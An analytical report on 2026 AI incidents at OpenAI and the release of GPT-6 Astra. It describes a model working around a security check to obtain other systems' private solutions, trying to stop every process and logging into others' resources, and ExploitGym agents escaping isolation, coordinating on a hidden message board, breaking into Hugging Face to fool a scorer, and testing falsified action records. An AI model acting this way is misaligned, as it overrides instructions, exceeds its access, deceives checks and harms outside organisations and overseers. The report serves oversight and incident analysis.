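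OpenAI quickly withdrew the entry. The harm was slight, but OpenAI could not take the information back because other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite the withdrawn entry, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest.

In another case, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions to the problem it was working on. The solutions were private, but the model tried to obtain them. When a security check blocked it, the model worked around the check and told the user it had done so. OpenAI concluded that approving actions one at a time was no longer enough, because each step in a long task can look acceptable even when the result is not.

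The company paused access to the model and made four changes. It built new tests from the failures it had seen. It trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, because its models tended to lose track of them. It added a monitor that follows a whole task and can pause it. It also gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing.

To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. In one missed case, the model tried to shut down every process it had permission to stop, and failed only because the command timed out. In another, it logged in without a good reason to other computing resources assigned to its user, and tried but failed to get into some belonging to other employees.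 OpenAI then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had not seen the model get round the safeguards in any serious way.

### Containing a tendency or removing it

Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for pausing the model and for a candid report, but objected that the company had mostly learned to catch the attempts without removing the model's motivation to make them. In his view, the model put finishing the task ahead of its users' instructions and had not simply forgotten that it should stay in its sandbox, so better memory for instructions may have helped only a little. He argued that a smarter model with the same priorities will find gaps in the current monitor's coverage.

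Mowshowitz also noted that OpenAI learned of these escapes largely from the model's own output, usually a report that it had completed its task. If a model left its sandbox for a reason other than completing its task, its output might not reveal the escape.

OpenAI answers this kind of criticism by arguing for gradual deployment. It says no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, so it gives a few people access, watches closely, and withdraws the model if something goes wrong. It can then turn the failures into better tests before it widens access. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon thought it a good sign for safety that the company had taken down a popular system even though doing so hurt its own research. Dean Ball, who also works at OpenAI, argued for careful measurement and an engineering mentality, and warned against both alarmism and complacency.

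Mowshowitz accepts that gradual deployment gives early warnings. The disagreement is about whether OpenAI used this one to fix the cause or only the symptom, and the company's report does not settle it. OpenAI said that improving on the new tests also made the model behave more safely in use, so it did more than strengthen the restrictions on the model. But it published no figures for how often the model still tried to exceed its limits, the rate Mowshowitz most wanted to see fall.

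### When the attack on Hugging Face began

OpenAI published its account of the long-running model on the day its staff first linked OpenAI's agents to a break-in at Hugging Face. The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working exploit. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on isolation to prevent harm. The agents were supposed to have no contact with the internet or each other.

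The July attack originated in training weeks earlier. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left messages for each other during training and reached the internet | An internal team noticed both |
| 26–27 June | Took control of a shared internal service during a cybersecurity test | Staff investigated an alert and let the test continue |
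| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Staff discovered the takeover, rebuilt the service and resumed testing |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | Did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's systems | Did not notice |
| 19–20 July | Attacked OpenAI's own systems | Staff followed up an alert and found the link to Hugging Face |

Hugging Face's security team noticed the attack first. It stopped the agents and disclosed the incident on 16 July, without knowing whose agents they were. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know for about a week that its agents were responsible.

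In its first public statement on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The later timeline suggests that this overstated the team's role. The 19 July alert concerned an attack on OpenAI's own systems, and staff made the connection only after they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

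OpenAI admits that some early signs could have led it to respond sooner. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, emphasise that the company had known since late May that its models were getting onto the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlights the alert of 27 June. The staff who handled it had already worked out that agents were using an improvised message board to move through the network, but decided the test did not need to stop.

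Staff seem to have treated each event as an ordinary security fault. In early July they closed the gaps the agents had used and restarted the tests two days after taking the service offline. The leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents talking to each other. OpenAI now says this kind of behaviour does not fit neatly into its usual categories of safety or security incident. More monitoring would have helped, but people had some of the evidence and had no rule for what to do with it.

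OpenAI also looked for causes in the models' training. In some training tasks, the intended tools were missing or broken, and models earned rewards by probing their surroundings for another way to succeed. Such probing became more frequent during one of the training runs for the model that led the attack. OpenAI had also trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes they generalised this to cooperating by other means.

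Agents mostly used the message board to discuss tasks that no model had ever solved. These made up 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up as any other. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work.

### What outside investigators found

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. Three investigators spent six days at the company and read about 1,300 records of agents' work, including their unedited chains of thought. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Of the agents, 700 joined the attack. One agent acted as coordinator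 and handed out hundreds of assignments.

METR's investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI had given the usual explanation, that the agents wanted to steal the answers to the test. But METR found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents could already produce a valid answer to any task without solving it. They worried that the scorer would check how they had got an answer and fail them for cheating.

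Hundreds of agents helped attack a company largely to get past a check that, as METR understands it, OpenAI had not switched on. Some also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained small tests of this. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, adds in a summary that the agents were trying to deceive a scoring program and rarely seemed to want to deceive people. This makes the episode look more like an extreme case of reward hacking than a plot against OpenAI.

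METR took no payment for the investigation, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. OpenAI chose the period to be studied and could remove any non-public information from the report, but METR said nothing removed was important to its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise. The investigators could not run the main model because OpenAI had restricted access to it. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and those agents made mistakes. Their remit did not include how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether OpenAI had responded well.

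METR also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. It acknowledged that this affected some of its judgements about drafting and redactions, but it stands by its conclusions.

### What OpenAI changed, and what critics made of it

OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests and, by 25 July, all training and use of the main model and others derived from it. Besides expanding its monitoring and isolating its research systems more thoroughly, it promised to change how it handles warnings. Its plan sets severity levels for misaligned behaviour, names the teams that must respond to each, and clarifies who can pause or end the work. It will also audit models it uses only internally or to train other models. These steps address the decision of 27 June more directly than a better sandbox would.

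The company said the safeguards on its public products would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. In early experiments, those products' software and standing instructions cut the models' tendency to attack surrounding systems more than a hundredfold. This is evidence that the tendency depends heavily on the setting, but it is less reassuring because developers have to turn such safeguards off to run the tests.

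Forlini noted that OpenAI had not published the exact instructions it gave the agents. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that the report quoted almost none of the models' reasoning and treated the problem as mostly practical. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote in a personal essay that the incident was a major warning shot, and possibly the last one people will get.

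iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise* summarises a less favourable review of the agents by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, with contributions from nearly 700 heads of security. The agents found unknown flaws with great skill, but they also repeated steps that had already worked, issued meaningless commands and left evidence that made the attack easier to unravel. The reviewers considered the attack a failure because the agents did not get the ExploitGym answers, but if METR is right about the motive, those answers were not the main goal. The evidence of clumsiness holds either way, although the reviewers warn that later models may be less careless.

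### GPT-6 Astra: one finding and several pauses

OpenAI has stressed that Astra took no part in the attack on Hugging Face, but its technical report says that another internal model from the same family, with different later training, was among those that attacked OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. So when the company learned how capable Astra was, it was already worried about what its models might do.

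OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High for cybersecurity. In the first week of August, automated tests and expert assessments of Astra showed a large improvement. On the evening of 6 August, staff concluded that they could not rule out the Critical level, and OpenAI announced this conclusion the next day. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and would ask government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model.

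Some news reports conflated this pause with others that had different causes. Mowshowitz separated them, and OpenAI's posts of 18 August and 1 September give most of the dates.

| Work that OpenAI held back | Reason | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Research that let frontier models run code or use the internet | The attack on Hugging Face | Stopped at once, then resumed task by task |
| Some RL on models intended for release, including Astra | The attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks |
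| Work on Astra in environments that were not secure enough | Possible Critical ability | From 7 August until each environment met the new standard |
| The largest planned RL run, for a later version of Astra | Both, and the need for more evidence of alignment | Until 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental runs | New security and safety requirements | Still on hold on 1 September |

So the two-week pause was mainly a response to the attack, and only the third row follows directly from the finding about Astra. On 18 August OpenAI said that a significant number of Astra tasks were still waiting to move to the more secure systems, and that safety and alignment work would move first.

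Altman gave a further reason for slowing down in an interview that Mowshowitz quotes, saying that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". In a public statement reported in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026), he also said that OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities outpaced safety.

### What justified releasing Astra

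On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached Critical. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system, both well protected, and turned them into working attacks. In the same post, the company said its safeguards reduced the risk enough to release the model, which came out that month as GPT-6 Astra.

Its argument covered two dangers, that people would misuse the model and that the model would act without permission. OpenAI had trained Astra to refuse more reliably to reduce misuse. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of prompts designed to trick it into helping with attacks, compared with 59% for Sol. The other 8.5% still succeeded, and an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59% of the time. OpenAI therefore also uses classifiers to look for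 misuse and treats suspicious accounts more strictly.

OpenAI also limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group at first, including the US government, according to Fortune (2026). It planned to extend access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. This resembles Project Glasswing, except that Anthropic had kept the whole model back, while OpenAI offered the general public a version with its most dangerous skills restricted. In a 7 August post quoted by Fiegerman (2026) in *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards*, Altman had already said that keeping powerful models "to a chosen few" was not a good strategy.

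OpenAI's main evidence on unauthorised action was the test it had built from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, in which Sol often attacked an off-limits target and Astra never did. Astra also did not try to get round a reviewing model that had refused it permission. As a second defence, OpenAI added to the public version the kind of monitoring it uses internally, which can stop a task partway through. The company warned that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

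These are reasonable grounds, and they are more specific than anything the Preparedness Framework required. The weakest is the claim about Astra's own conduct, because OpenAI had just learned how its models failed, trained the next one to do better and tested it on a similar situation. The result is therefore better evidence about a repeat of the July attack than about a new kind of failure. Monitoring is meant to catch new kinds of failure, but roon, an OpenAI employee quoted by Mowshowitz, warned that monitors break down, that people tire of false alarms, and that only aligning the models will work in the end.

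### Arguments over the slowdown

Most outside experts quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* welcomed OpenAI's caution. John Strand, who owns a security company, did not think it was enough. He said AI companies had spent more than a year warning others about the need for safeguards without adopting them themselves, and he called for outside oversight. Nick Mo, who runs another security company, argued instead that open models already have similar abilities, so restricting paying customers only makes defence harder. The AI Security Institute's tests suggest that open models were some months behind, which weakens his argument but does not refute it.

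Jeffrey Ladish of the safety group Palisade Research said that OpenAI should have paused Astra earlier, after the attack on Hugging Face, according to Techlusive's *Why OpenAI paused work on Astra AI model after internal cybersecurity tests* (2026). OpenAI later said that its two-week pause after the attack had covered some of Astra's training, which partly answers his criticism.

Joshua Saxe, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, saw the pause as ordinary self-interest, because no company wants to train models that attack its own systems and expose it to lawsuits. Mowshowitz agreed that OpenAI had little choice but still gave it credit, because he thought a company that won't slow down even out of self-interest is unlikely to do so for other reasons.

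Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, worried that if the company stops an agent that a monitor has caught and then keeps training the model, the model may gradually learn to avoid being caught. An OpenAI researcher replied that the details still needed work. The company's later rule, which leaves the reward unchanged when a monitor flags a sample, addresses part of the problem.

Anthropic, by contrast, said at the time that its own safeguards prevented the kind of misalignment that might call for such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This claim was hard to reconcile with Anthropic's disclosure a few weeks earlier that Claude models had broken into outside organisations during tests. In November, Anthropic delayed a training run of its own.

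### Cases that developers chose and told

| Case | What the developer expected | What appeared | What revealed it, and when | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Models that find flaws better than they exploit them | Working exploits for major software | Trials on real software, before a limited release | Access for selected defenders only |
| OpenAI's long-running model, July | A blocked model would stop and report back | Persistent attempts to exceed its limits | Monitored use by staff, after existing tests missed it | A pause, new tests and monitoring, then limited access |
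| Hugging Face, July | Agents isolated from the internet and each other | Hundreds of agents cooperating in an attack | The victim's security team, a week before OpenAI knew of its own role | Shutting down the models and tightening research systems |
| GPT-6 Astra, August | An ability no higher than High, as in earlier models | An ability that OpenAI later rated Critical | Planned tests and expert assessments, weeks before release | Paused work, stronger safeguards and restricted access |

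Developers found the two abilities before release by testing for hacking, a danger they had listed years earlier. The two tendencies were discovered when models were already causing problems. Four cases are too few to prove a pattern, but they are consistent with a weakness in the written rules, which track what models can do more closely than how they behave.

These cases are good evidence that such surprises can happen and that a developer's tests can miss them. One case is enough to show this, and companies have little reason to invent embarrassing failures. OpenAI, for example, gained nothing by admitting that its staff had let the June test continue.

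A claim that a model is alarmingly powerful deserves more suspicion, because it can also serve as advertising. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI kept its report on the long-running model off its official social media account because it feared people would see it as self-promotion.

The four cases can't show how often models surprise their developers, or how often developers notice. Anthropic and OpenAI chose to publish three of them, and Hugging Face had made the fourth public before OpenAI knew it was involved. A company that looks less carefully, or publishes less, will have fewer known cases. The cases also can't show how well the responses worked. If a model causes no further trouble after a pause, the new safeguards may have prevented it, or the same situation may not have come up again.

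Outsiders can only partly check this. In the Hugging Face case, investigators with access to the records changed the account of why the attack happened. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, left their test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. It did not run the models or analyse their training data in its own investigation at OpenAI.
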